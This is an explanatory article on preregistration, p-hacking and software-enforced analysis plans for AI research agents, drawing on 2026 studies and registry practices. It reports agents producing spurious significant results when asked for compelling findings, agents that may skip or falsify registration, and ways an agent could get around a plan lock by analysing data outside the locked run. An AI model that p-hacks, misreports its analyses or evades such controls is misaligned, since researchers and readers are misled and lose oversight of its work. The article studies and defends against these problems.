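# Preregistration and locked analysis plans for AI research agents

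## Preregistration, p-hacking and AI research agents

Preregistration means putting a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated record before anyone collects or sees the data. Medical journals made it routine for clinical trials, and psychologists took it up in the 2010s. In 2026, several researchers proposed extending it to AI research agents, which are language models that plan, write and run analyses or experiments with little human direction. Researchers already use such systems. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents, which read files, write programs and run them.

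An agent can run hundreds of versions of an analysis overnight. The proposals respond to the worry that the agent, or the person who launched it, will report whichever version looks best. This would be a problem even if each version were correct on its own, because a statistical test's stated false-positive rate assumes that the analysis wasn't chosen for its result.

### What a p-value guarantees

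A study might test whether a rise in the minimum wage changed employment. The null hypothesis is that it had no effect. Even if that is true, employment in the affected region will differ a little from employment elsewhere by chance, and a p-value expresses how surprising the observed gap would then be. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as its actual value. A p-value of 0.03 therefore means that if the null hypothesis and the model's other assumptions hold, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

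Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p ≤ 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. If a researcher fixes one valid test in advance and the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false positive is at most the significance threshold, written α, which here is 0.05, or 1 in 20.

That cap covers one test. Suppose a researcher runs m independent tests and none of the effects is real. Each test stays non-significant with probability 1 − α, all m of them do so with probability (1 − α)^m, and the chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α at 0.05 this grows quickly:

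| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A researcher who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise at the 5% significance level has a nearly two in three chance of finding at least one significant result. If the researcher reports only that result, readers will think the chance of a false positive was 5%.

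Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the tests are rarely independent and the formula usually overstates the false-positive rate. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated the rate for choices psychologists routinely made, using 15,000 simulated samples with no effect in them. Choosing among two correlated outcome measures and their average gave a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Testing after 20 observations per condition, then adding 10 more if the result was not significant, gave 7.7%. The freedom to control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, gave 11.7%, and the freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would get a false positive 60.7% of the time. They also demonstrated the problem with real participants. Using genuine data and a standard test, they found that students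 who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040).

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each. But the correction works only if that number includes every test the researcher ran. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses the researcher ran, which ones, and how they chose which to report.

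### p-hacking, HARKing and forking paths

p-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. It takes no dishonesty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), in *Pre-registration*, give the example of a researcher deciding whether to exclude participants who failed an attention check. Excluding them is defensible, since they were not paying attention. Keeping them is defensible too, since the exclusions might fall more heavily on one condition than on another. Someone who tries both will tend to find good reasons for the version that worked, and may later forget that there was another.

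HARKing is short for hypothesizing after the results are known. *HARKing* (1998), the article that introduced the term, defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it all along. A researcher can do this by changing the hypothesis without changing the analysis.

Researchers can also go wrong without trying several analyses. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who look at their data, run a single sensible test and report it, but would have run a different, equally sensible test had the data come out differently. In its example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test framed around health care and Republicans to do better on one framed around the military. The researcher has a theory to explain the pattern if it appears only among men (men are more ideological) or only among women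 (women are more sensitive to context). The researcher can also choose how to treat independents and where to cut a seven-point scale of party identification.

Gelman and Loken express the difference in notation. Let y be the data and φ the set of analytic choices. A test with choices fixed beforehand is T(y; φ). On the forking paths, the test is T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. Deliberate fishing means computing many tests and keeping the best. Researchers suspected of forking often reply that they did not fish. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because their choices could still have depended on the data.

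Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to question researchers about analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on what a procedure would have produced on other data. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to accept questions about what they would have done with other data. If a researcher ran only one test but would have chosen a different one had the data been different, a complete log of their work would show one test, and a Bonferroni correction for one test changes nothing.

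### How researchers preregister

Preregistration deals with this by fixing φ before y is known. According to Simmons and colleagues (2021), a plan typically specifies the hypothesis, the independent variables, the dependent variables and how to score them, any control variables, how the researchers will settle the sample size, the rules for excluding observations, and the exact form of the key analysis. Vague entries defeat the purpose because an entry like "a measure of mood" leaves the researcher free to choose among several scores later. A usable plan names the two survey questions, gives the scale, and states that mood is the answer to one minus the answer to the other. A plan may contain branches if the researcher writes them down first, such as an alternative test to use if a variable is not normally distributed. It should also contain a decision rule, the condition under which the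 result will count as supporting the hypothesis.

Researchers file these plans in public registries. ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Social scientists mostly use two others, OSF and AsPredicted. OSF, a platform of the nonprofit Center for Open Science, has passed 100,000 registrations. Each one receives a permanent identifier, and the Internet Archive preserves the collection (Center for Open Science, *Surpassing 100,000 Registrations on OSF*). AsPredicted, from the Wharton Credibility Lab, is simpler. A researcher answers nine questions and gets a time-stamped PDF with its own web address.

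OSF and AsPredicted differ in what outsiders can see. A researcher can keep an OSF plan private for up to four years, but then it becomes public, and withdrawing it leaves a public notice. According to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025), an AsPredicted plan stays private unless an author publishes it, after which nobody can modify it, and the site has no searchable directory. Someone could therefore file ten AsPredicted plans and publish only the one whose prediction came true, and readers could not count the rest.

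That matters because registering a plan does not by itself solve the problem of multiple testing. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists reporting all planned analyses as a key feature of preregistration. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* describes a plan with 100 tests, five of which reach p < 0.05. That is the number expected by chance alone, so a paper that discussed only those five would mislead readers even though every test was in the plan.

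Preregistration is also difficult when the data already exist, a pressing problem for agents because they often start from a folder of existing files. The Center for Open Science allows plans for such data if the researchers certify what they have already seen, but warns that even a simple summary table can influence the choice of test. It acknowledges that standards for effective preregistration with existing data do not yet exist.

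A registered report goes further, by bringing in reviewers before there are results. The format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and has two stages:

1. At Stage 1 the researchers submit the question, the rationale, the design and the analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method could answer it. The journal may reject the proposal, ask for revisions or grant in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish whatever the results turn out to be.
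2. The researchers then carry out the study and submit the full paper for Stage 2. Reviewers check that the work followed the plan, weigh any deviations, and ask whether the conclusions follow from the data. They may not reject the paper because the result was null.

An ordinary preregistration gets no such scrutiny. Nobody need read it until the paper appears, and often nobody has promised to publish anything.

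Both formats allow unplanned work, but they separate confirmatory analysis, which the researcher fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory analysis, chosen afterwards. Most hypotheses arise from exploration, and missing a real effect may be the more serious error at that stage. But a researcher cannot use the same data both to suggest a hypothesis and to test it. The label helps a reader judge how severe the test was, meaning how likely the claim was to fail if it was false. In the 2011 simulations, a false claim failed 95% of the time under one fixed test, but about 39% of the time when the researcher had all four freedoms. The published p-value could be the same in both cases, and a reader could tell them apart only by checking the plan. A plan gives little protection against fraud or a hidden confound in the design, as Simmons and colleagues acknowledge.

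### One run of an AI research agent

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, find that most systems whose developers call them AI scientists share a few components: a literature search tool, the ability to run code and other tools, several agents in different roles (usually including a critic), rounds of revision in response to the critic, and a memory or shared notebook. A minority also control laboratory equipment. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools and data and determines what it may run.

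Gunsilius and colleagues use the minimum-wage question to describe a typical run. With some detail filled in, it goes like this:

1. **Question.** A researcher puts the datasets in a folder, starts the agent and types a prompt. The prompt may prescribe a particular design, or it may just ask for something interesting. If the researcher has rewritten it after seeing an earlier run's results, the data have already shaped the study.
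2. **Inspection.** The agent opens the files and looks at the variables and some summaries. It may notice that employment fell more among teenagers than among adults, and settle on teenagers as the population to study.
3. **Code.** The agent decides which records to drop, how to construct the employment variable, which regions to compare and what to control for. Any of these decisions can respond to what it saw during inspection.
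4. **Preliminary analyses and revision.** The agent runs the code, reads the estimates and p-values, and changes something. Often it is fixing a real bug. But an agent that hunts for bugs after a null result and stops hunting after a significant one is selecting on the outcome, even if every repair is correct.
5. **Report.** The agent settles on an estimate and writes it up. It can leave out the other versions, and it can present teenagers as the group it meant to study from the start.

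The choice at the inspection step is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose that the wage rise affected nobody, that the estimates for teenagers and adults are independent and equally precise, and that the agent tests whichever group shows the larger change. Although the agent computes only one p-value, and does so correctly, its false-positive rate is 9.75%, the rate for two tests at the 5% level, because the larger change is significant whenever either group's change is. Open-ended requests give agents far more choices. On simulated data with no effects, four frontier agents asked for a compelling finding reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

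### Agents as subjects, and three positions on agents as researchers

"Preregistration for AI agents" can mean preregistering experiments on agents or preregistering research that agents carry out. Vaccaro writes about experiments in which people study agents, for instance by having them play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. The choices to fix in advance are the human experimenter's: which model, prompt wording and settings to use, and how to treat a refusal. Bisht and colleagues and Gunsilius and colleagues write about agents that do the research. The cases overlap when an agent runs experiments on other models, and extra attempts are easy to make in both. But a person who experiments on agents is bound by the plan they sign, whereas when an agent does the research, a person may sign the plan and the agent may then make most of the choices.

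There are three main positions on preregistration for AI research agents. The first is that the agent or its user should file hypotheses and planned analyses where others can find them, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Bisht and colleagues want a central repository for all AI-generated hypotheses, and Vaccaro argues for registering experiments on agents for much the same reasons. The second, stricter position is that software should enforce the plan. The harness records a hash of the plan and code (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes) and blocks any other code from running on the data. The third position, held by Gunsilius and colleagues, is to let the agent search freely and correct for the search afterwards. They reset the agent, rerun it on subsamples of the data, estimate how much more often it picks its analysis when the result looks favourable,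 and adjust the p-value accordingly. They accept that specifying everything in the prompt would remove this source of error, but object that it would also remove the flexibility for which people use agents.

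## The case for having agents register their plans

Vaccaro compares kinds of research by the cost of another attempt and the number of defensible ways to run the study. A psychologist can design an experiment in many ways, but she will try only a few because each new version means recruiting and paying more participants. A machine-learning researcher can rerun a benchmark (a standard test for models) for almost nothing, but has to use the same test set and scoring as everyone else. Experiments on AI agents can be designed as flexibly as the psychologist's, yet another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Readers of the finished paper cannot tell how many versions came before the published one.

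Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper on language models as simulated economic subjects, in which Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has much to offer when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. They argued that preregistration suits ordinary experiments because high fixed costs already discourage people from searching for a favourable result. Vaccaro replies that if cost no longer discourages searching, something else has to. She points to PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews. Anyone can reanalyse published literature for free, as often as they like, and researchers came to endorse the registry because reviewers had so much freedom over which studies to include and which outcomes to count.

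### The choices a plan has to fix

Vaccaro lists more than two dozen choices open to someone who experiments on agents. Her agents are mostly research subjects, but the main choices have close counterparts when an agent does the research:

| Choice | When an agent is the subject | When an agent does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reporting only the model that behaved as predicted | Rerunning the study with another agent and keeping the better result |
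| Prompt | Rewording the instructions until the expected behaviour appears | Rewording the request after seeing an earlier run |
| Temperature (how random the model's word choice is) | Adjusting it until the answers fit | Repeating the same request, since each run comes out differently |
| Retries | Asking again only after a refusal or an awkward answer | Repairing and rerunning code only after a disappointing result |
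| Parsing (turning free text into data) | Changing how ambiguous answers count | Changing how to clean the records and which to drop |

Design choices multiply into many possible versions of an experiment. To show how many, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like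 anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

Some of that spread probably reflects real differences across the nine models and five questions. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring bias.

Because there are so many ways to vary an experiment, her template for a plan goes well beyond the usual entries. Researchers give the exact model version, because "GPT-4" covers several, and the date they accessed it, because providers can change a model without renaming it. They include every prompt word for word. They state the temperature, the limits on output length and retries, and how they will handle refusals. If a second model will score the answers, they fix its version and prompt too. To claim that a result holds across models, they must name all the models in advance and report the results for each.

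The template also has an entry for pilot history, which covers how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one may be good practice, but readers should know about it, since the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. With human researchers, this entry depends on memory and honesty. An agent's harness could fill it in automatically from a log of every run, so in this respect registration should suit agents better than people.

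Vaccaro also allows for staged plans, such as a rule that the researcher will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (word fragments) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%. This partly answers the complaint that a fixed plan wastes an agent's ability to adapt, though only for adaptations that someone foresaw. To address another complaint, that any single version is an arbitrary choice among thousands, she suggests registering a set of versions with a rule for combining their results.

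She argues that researchers should register their plans even if they publish their code. Rerunning the final version can reproduce the numbers, but it doesn't reveal the versions the researcher abandoned. Reviewers could search for alternatives themselves, but few have the time, and the researcher already knows what was tried.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A human study's plan is credible largely because the data do not exist when the researcher files it. This safeguard is lost when a language model produces the data. Researchers increasingly have models label or score text and then run statistical tests on the labels. They can run the model before filing the plan, find a prompt that gives the result they want, and register that prompt.

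Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to get round this by using a model that nobody has released yet. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, with complete freedom to experiment.
2. The researcher registers the finished procedure, including prompts, settings, exclusions and tests, together with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
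3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model, and this run is the confirmatory analysis.

The eligibility rule is the hardest part to write. It must be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies, even though companies constantly add and retire model families. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the families and setting thresholds such as a price limit, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum rate of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what the researcher will do if an entirely new family appears, or if the chosen model fails and the next one has to be used. They supply a version of the AsPredicted form with these entries. Researchers can then truthfully answer no to its first question, whether the data already exist.

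The protocol relies on two facts: nobody can tune a prompt against a model they cannot run, and a prompt that produces a false result on one model often fails to do so on another. The second was tested on two tasks with known answers.

In one task, a model had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had capable language models, so Thomas and colleagues assumed that none were written by AI. In the other, a model read two consecutive days of a person's food diary and said which day had fewer calories. The imagined researcher wanted to show that a diet intervention between the two days had worked. There had been no intervention, and the second day had fewer calories in 49% of the 100 pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or picked the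 second day in at least 53% of pairs.

They tried 11 configurations. One was a plain prompt, and five changed its wording. Of those five, one asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, one gave detailed criteria, one dropped leading hints, one supplied worked examples, and one called the method promising and added rules for unclear cases. Two more kept the plain prompt but changed how randomly the model chose its words, and the last three submitted ten items at a time. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen were already out when the study's own plan was registered on 25 March 2026, and six came out later.

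Their main measure is the mitigation rate, the share of hacks that fail on the next model. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c hacks model m, and 0 if it does not. Let next(m, c) be the next model released that gives usable answers under c. Then:

mitigation rate = (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0) ÷ (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model)

On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, or 73.9% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%). On the food diaries, 32 of 44 failed, or 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%).

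These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a configuration would count as a hack anyway. On the food diaries, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) counted as hacks. Among configurations that had just hacked one model, 27% hacked the next. Choosing a configuration that worked on the current model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, as the protocol's supporters would hope. But most of these hacks look like noise around a lenient threshold. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that. So we can learn little from the diary results about a prompt biased enough to push every model in the same direction.

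The peer reviews provide some evidence that hacks persist. Only 12% of combinations in the peer reviews crossed the threshold, but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model. Four of the six hacks that carried over came from submitting ten reviews at a time, which raised the number of false "AI" labels on three successive models from Google and Anthropic.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. The first eligible release after they registered was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small number, and six of the seven came from the food diaries. Their plan also left GPT 5.4 off the list of pilot models because it had only recently come out. That omission seems harmless, since all five configurations that had hacked GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before GPT 5.4, also failed on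 Grok 4.20.

A more cunning researcher might register whichever configuration scored highest on the latest model or had hacked the most models so far. Even then, the mitigation rate stayed at 60% or above. It was at least 50% when the eligible models came from a single company, though the numbers were small. When the diary data were resampled to build in a true difference, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

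The protection comes from having to choose a configuration before the model is available. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration would not have worked, because four of the six later models could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a real researcher could try many more than 11.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. It covers two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and it uses fixed thresholds instead of p-values. They avoided p-values for the peer reviews because if the true share is exactly zero, a single "AI" label contradicts the null hypothesis and the usual test breaks down. The food diaries did not have this problem, and a version with p-values and corrections for multiple tests remains to be done.

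The protocol's narrow scope is a larger limit for AI research agents. Thomas and colleagues want autonomous systems to adopt it whenever they run an analysis that depends on a language model's output. That would cover an agent that has a model classify 10,000 news articles. It would not help with the minimum-wage study, because the employment records don't change when a new model is released, and an agent can search them any number of times before it files a plan.

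### A central register of agents' hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose a rule that would cover both cases by requiring an AI scientist to enter each hypothesis in a structured, machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. They observe that outside clinical trials, many researchers have avoided preregistration because of the extra work. For an agent the work is trivial, since the pipeline can file the entry with an API call (an automatic request from one program to another), and leaving it out would then take a deliberate decision.

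If everyone complied, the register would show how many hypotheses were tested, which readers need to know to correct for multiple tests and currently don't. The number matters across laboratories as well as within one. If twenty groups each have an agent test the same false hypothesis once, on independent data, the risk of at least one false positive is the same as if one researcher had run all twenty tests, even though no group searched for a positive result.

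Agents may be especially prone to this, because they tend to come up with similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about a hundred scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. On the materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure of diversity, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology papers, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Bisht and colleagues suggest using the register to train later systems to propose ideas that others have not already tried.

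Proponents also value a register as a record of failure. Journals publish few negative results, so models learn little about what does not work. In a 2016 study that proponents cite, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Agents would have to return to the register and enter their results, because hypotheses alone would not provide such data.

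*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives a rough measure of the null results missing from a literature. Its "null result gap" is the share of hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, a large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies, so if the literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successes, the gap is 0.56. An agent asked for ways to improve self-control might find years of positive papers on ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use, and miss the large preregistered study that found little support for it.

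Chauhan estimates that searching the literature, summarising it and having another model judge the result could together multiply this distortion by 2.18. The estimate multiplies three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) adapted from related research rather than measured in a working system, so an increase is more credible than its estimated size. As part of a remedy, Chauhan proposes databases of null results for AI systems to learn from, and a register that recorded outcomes could supply those results.

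### Registered reports and mandates

Registered reports would remove much of the incentive for agents, or their users, to keep running analyses until they find something publishable, because once a journal has accepted the plan, a null result is publishable too. They would also make better use of reviewers' effort. Someone would still have to review the plans, but examining one plan is easier than working out which of several hundred overnight analyses a paper came from.

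Machine learning researchers have already tried preregistration on a small scale. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a workshop at the leading AI conference NeurIPS reviewed experimental protocols before results existed in 2020. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter alternative: a template that fixes the question, data, metrics and baselines of a prediction study before anyone uses the test set. The compression project itself published each plan as a plain-text file in a public code repository before running the pilot.

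In June 2026 *Nature* opened registered reports to every discipline it covers, having previously limited them to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. It also now accepts work such as large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). These changes make the format better suited to materials science, biology and computing, where many research agents work.

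Existing data again pose a problem. *Nature* requires researchers doing secondary analyses to submit the plan before they access the data. Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines* (2026) normally require that authors have never had access to the dataset. A researcher who has already put the files in an agent's folder would have trouble meeting either condition.

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration for experiments on agents. At a minimum, she wants them to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not. She suggests separate tracks for preregistered studies as an incentive. She also asks funders to consider making registration a condition of grants, as the US National Institutes of Health does for clinical trials.

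Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue for mandatory preregistration across AI research in general, because governments have to judge the risks of AI from a fast-growing literature in which they cannot easily tell solid findings from flukes. By their figures, annual publications in information and computer science rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. They note that AI venues do not require preregistration, and that the NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main conference. They accept that a mandate would slow projects down, and it would also need publishers and reviewers to agree. The workshops' small size suggests that few AI researchers will register voluntarily, which supports a mandate but also suggests that researchers might resist it.

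### What venues require now

As of early December 2026, no journal, conference or registry appears to require agent-run studies to be preregistered. A likely place for such a rule was the Conference for AI Scientists, held online in July 2026 for papers in which AI systems did much or all of the work. Its *Call For Papers* asks authors to document which AI systems they used, how much autonomy those systems had, where humans intervened, and how others could replicate the research, but it does not ask for a plan made in advance.

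Some psychology journals have general rules that would also apply to studies by AI agents. Psychological Science requires authors to state whether they preregistered each study, considers the answer in editorial decisions, and separately requires them to disclose any use of AI. Cyberpsychology requires preregistration for all experimental studies from September 2026 (*The submission portal reopening & updated submission requirements*, 2026).

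The closest option to a registered-report route for this kind of work is a *Psychological Science* special issue on large language models in psychology, which accepted Stage 1 submissions until 15 October 2026. The journal's *Special Issue Call for Submissions* requires that others be able to reproduce the entire pipeline, and excludes workflows built on "black box commercial offerings". The commercial models that Thomas and colleagues tested would probably not meet that requirement.

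The organisations that run registries and preprint servers have been dealing with a different problem, the volume of AI-written papers. The Center for Open Science reports a noticeable rise in such submissions to OSF, where staff remove spam but do not assess quality, and it is still considering how to respond. Price (2026) reported in *Repositories* that SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, and released an AI policy the following March. If an agent can file a plan with one API call, registries may see a similar rise in submissions.

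### Registration as a promise

The most common objection is that registration relies on the researcher's honesty. A researcher can have an agent try many analyses, register the one with the best result, and declare that no data had been examined. They can also register several plans and report only the successful one.

Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie on the form, but argues that they would have to make specific false claims about how many prompts and models they tried, in a dated document that others can compare with their raw outputs and code. That makes lying riskier. The form also helps the larger number of researchers who are honest but forgetful.

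*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies on AI use have not produced reliable disclosure. A disclosure rule is weaker than a registered plan because it gives readers no earlier document to check the paper against. But the pilot history in Vaccaro's template is the same kind of disclosure, so readers should trust it less than the rest of the plan unless it comes with logs.

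Bisht and colleagues argue that when filing is automatic, evading it has to be deliberate. This holds if the developer builds the API call into the pipeline so that every experiment triggers it, because someone would then have to remove it on purpose. But if the agent is only instructed to register first, it may skip the step, or register one analysis and run another, without anyone having decided to cheat. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting the whole field to comply with a central repository would be difficult.

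Thomas and colleagues have the best answer for the studies it covers, which is to register the plan before the model being studied is released. Only the developer and people with early access can run the model before then, so anyone else's plan with an earlier date cannot have been tuned on it, and readers don't have to take the researcher's word for that. They do when the data already exist, because a registry can establish when a plan arrived but not whether the agent had already opened the files.

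## The case for enforcing the plan in software

A registered plan doesn't stop a human researcher from opening the data in any statistics program and running whatever analysis they like. An AI agent acts only through its harness, which can enforce the plan by blocking the agent from opening a file or running a script. This works whether the agent is trying to get a significant result or has lost track of its instructions after several hours of work.

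Software can also enforce the plan at the speed agents work. Nobody can compare hundreds of overnight analyses with the plan, but a harness can check a hash before every run with very little computation. If every test has to go through the harness, it can also count the tests.

Developers have built four kinds of mechanism, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Mechanism | What happens if the agent tries an unplanned analysis |
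|---|---|
| Written instruction | It runs, unless the agent holds back |
| Check before publication | It runs, but the software should block the paper |
| Lock on the plan and code | The official run won't start, but the agent may be able to analyse the data outside it |
| Harness that holds the data and the test | The agent cannot reach the data it would need |

### Instructions and publication checks

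K-Dense's *Introducing Science Superpowers* describes a free set of fifteen instruction files that load when an agent starts work. Their central rule, the "Iron Law", is "no confirmatory claim without a pre-registered prediction first". Before looking at an outcome, the agent writes a plan that includes the result that would prove its prediction wrong. It saves the plan as a git commit, a dated entry in the project's version history. The agent must label anything it runs outside the plan "exploratory".

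K-Dense calls these workflows mandatory, but they are text instructions for a model. Nothing stops an agent from breaking the rule by opening the dataset before it makes a plan. K-Dense doesn't report how often agents comply. The instructions are easy to install and may well help an agent that would otherwise forget to make a plan, but they still rely on the agent to follow them.

A publication check lets the agent run anything but inspects the record before a paper goes out. The project behind *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* had code for such a check, in the form of a hook, a small program that runs automatically when a certain event occurs. The hook would have stopped the project's autonomous agent from building a paper, editing a manuscript or pushing to the main branch unless a preregistration file was older than the final results.

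But none of the project's three settings files loads the hook, and there is no evidence that it ever ran. That left only the git timestamp, which the project's report calls "a record, not a gate". Connecting the hook as written would have been worse, because users would have trusted it despite its faulty claim detector. When run on the project's own 116-kilobyte manuscript, the detector found no quantitative claims, and in a separate test it parsed "50K tokens" as a temperature of 50 kelvin.

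Even a working publication check happens after the agent has seen every result. If the harness kept no log, the check can compare dates but cannot show how many analyses the agent ran before the one in the paper.

### Locks that stop a run

A lock checks the plan before the run. Otterson (2026) used one in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a July study of whether a second AI model could improve the software tests that a first model had written. The command that launched each experiment would not run unless the protocol file was byte-for-byte identical to the version committed to the project's repository.

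In the second of the study's two experiments, the software also controlled reruns. It blocked repeats of any run that had produced a valid score and allowed one retry of a run that crashed. This prevents selective bug-hunting, which a registry cannot detect. The rules applied twice. When one saved starting point failed to reproduce exactly, the software discarded every result that depended on it and drew a replacement. When an outside timeout killed another run, the software used the single retry.

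The lock stops unrecorded changes to the plan. Anyone can still change the plan by committing a new protocol before running it, and Otterson logged ten numbered amendments plus one to the prompt template.

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) locked much more. Its benchmark has AI agents manage four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year, and the study compared three language models with a numerical optimiser on 48 simulated sites. The run could not start unless the hashes of 167 files matched the recorded ones. The lock also covered the prompts, model and provider identities, commitments to the random seeds, and the computing environment. Ding and Feng locked the analysis code later, while the simulations were running but before any score existed.

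They left out the preregistration documents and recorded the hashes for those only afterwards, from a version they had pushed before the run. The omission seems to have done no harm, but it shows that a lock protects only the files someone has listed.

### Holding back the data and the test

A lock governs only the official run. If the agent also has the data and a Python interpreter, it can try fifty analyses in a scratch file, write the best one into a plan and pass every hash check. To prevent that, the harness has to control the data as well as the code.

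An agent can explore part of the data and test its conclusion once on the rest. *Autonomous data scientist* describes a research agent that does this with data from phones and wearable devices. The agent registers a hypothesis, downloads a dataset, splits off a holdout, explores the remainder and locks its analysis script. A separate validation program then checks the hashes of the script and the holdout and consults a ledger of earlier runs, so that it opens the holdout exactly once. The agent must also state in the plan how the data will be split. When one person contributes many records, the program forbids splitting rows at random, because that would put the same person on both sides. By default, it splits the data by whole participants or blocks of time instead.

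The system completed sixteen research cycles before an external rate limit paused it. Its findings were modest and included null results. This could be because the pipeline makes false positives hard to produce, or because the agent had few good ideas. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

### Sargsyan's architecture

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) goes further, with a design for systems that test thousands of hypotheses in sequence. In its running example, an agent tries to improve a program that classifies wines by their chemistry. The agent tries five ideas, such as rescaling the measurements, and has to decide after each one whether the improvement is real.

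The outer layer counts the tests. Sargsyan wrote it in Haskell, a programming language whose type system checks that the parts of a program fit together before the program can run. Only one function can give a verdict on an agent's hypothesis. It runs the experiment, receives the p-value, compares it with the current threshold and updates the record. Code that skips the update will not compile. The thresholds come from a published method called LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), in which each test uses up some of the tolerated error and each discovery restores part of it. In Sargsyan's worked example, the second idea has a p-value of 0.048. That would pass at the usual 0.05, but the threshold at that point is 0.00247, and the program has no way to use 0.05 instead.

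Careful counting does not help if the p-values are wrong, and a language model writes much of the code that produces them. So before the model writes anything, the Haskell program generates a Python skeleton. The model fills in a few functions, including the one that tries to improve the classifier, and the skeleton passes that function only the exploration data. The skeleton then loads the validation data itself, measures the errors of the old and new classifiers on each example, and runs a fixed statistical test on the differences, so the model cannot substitute a more favourable test.

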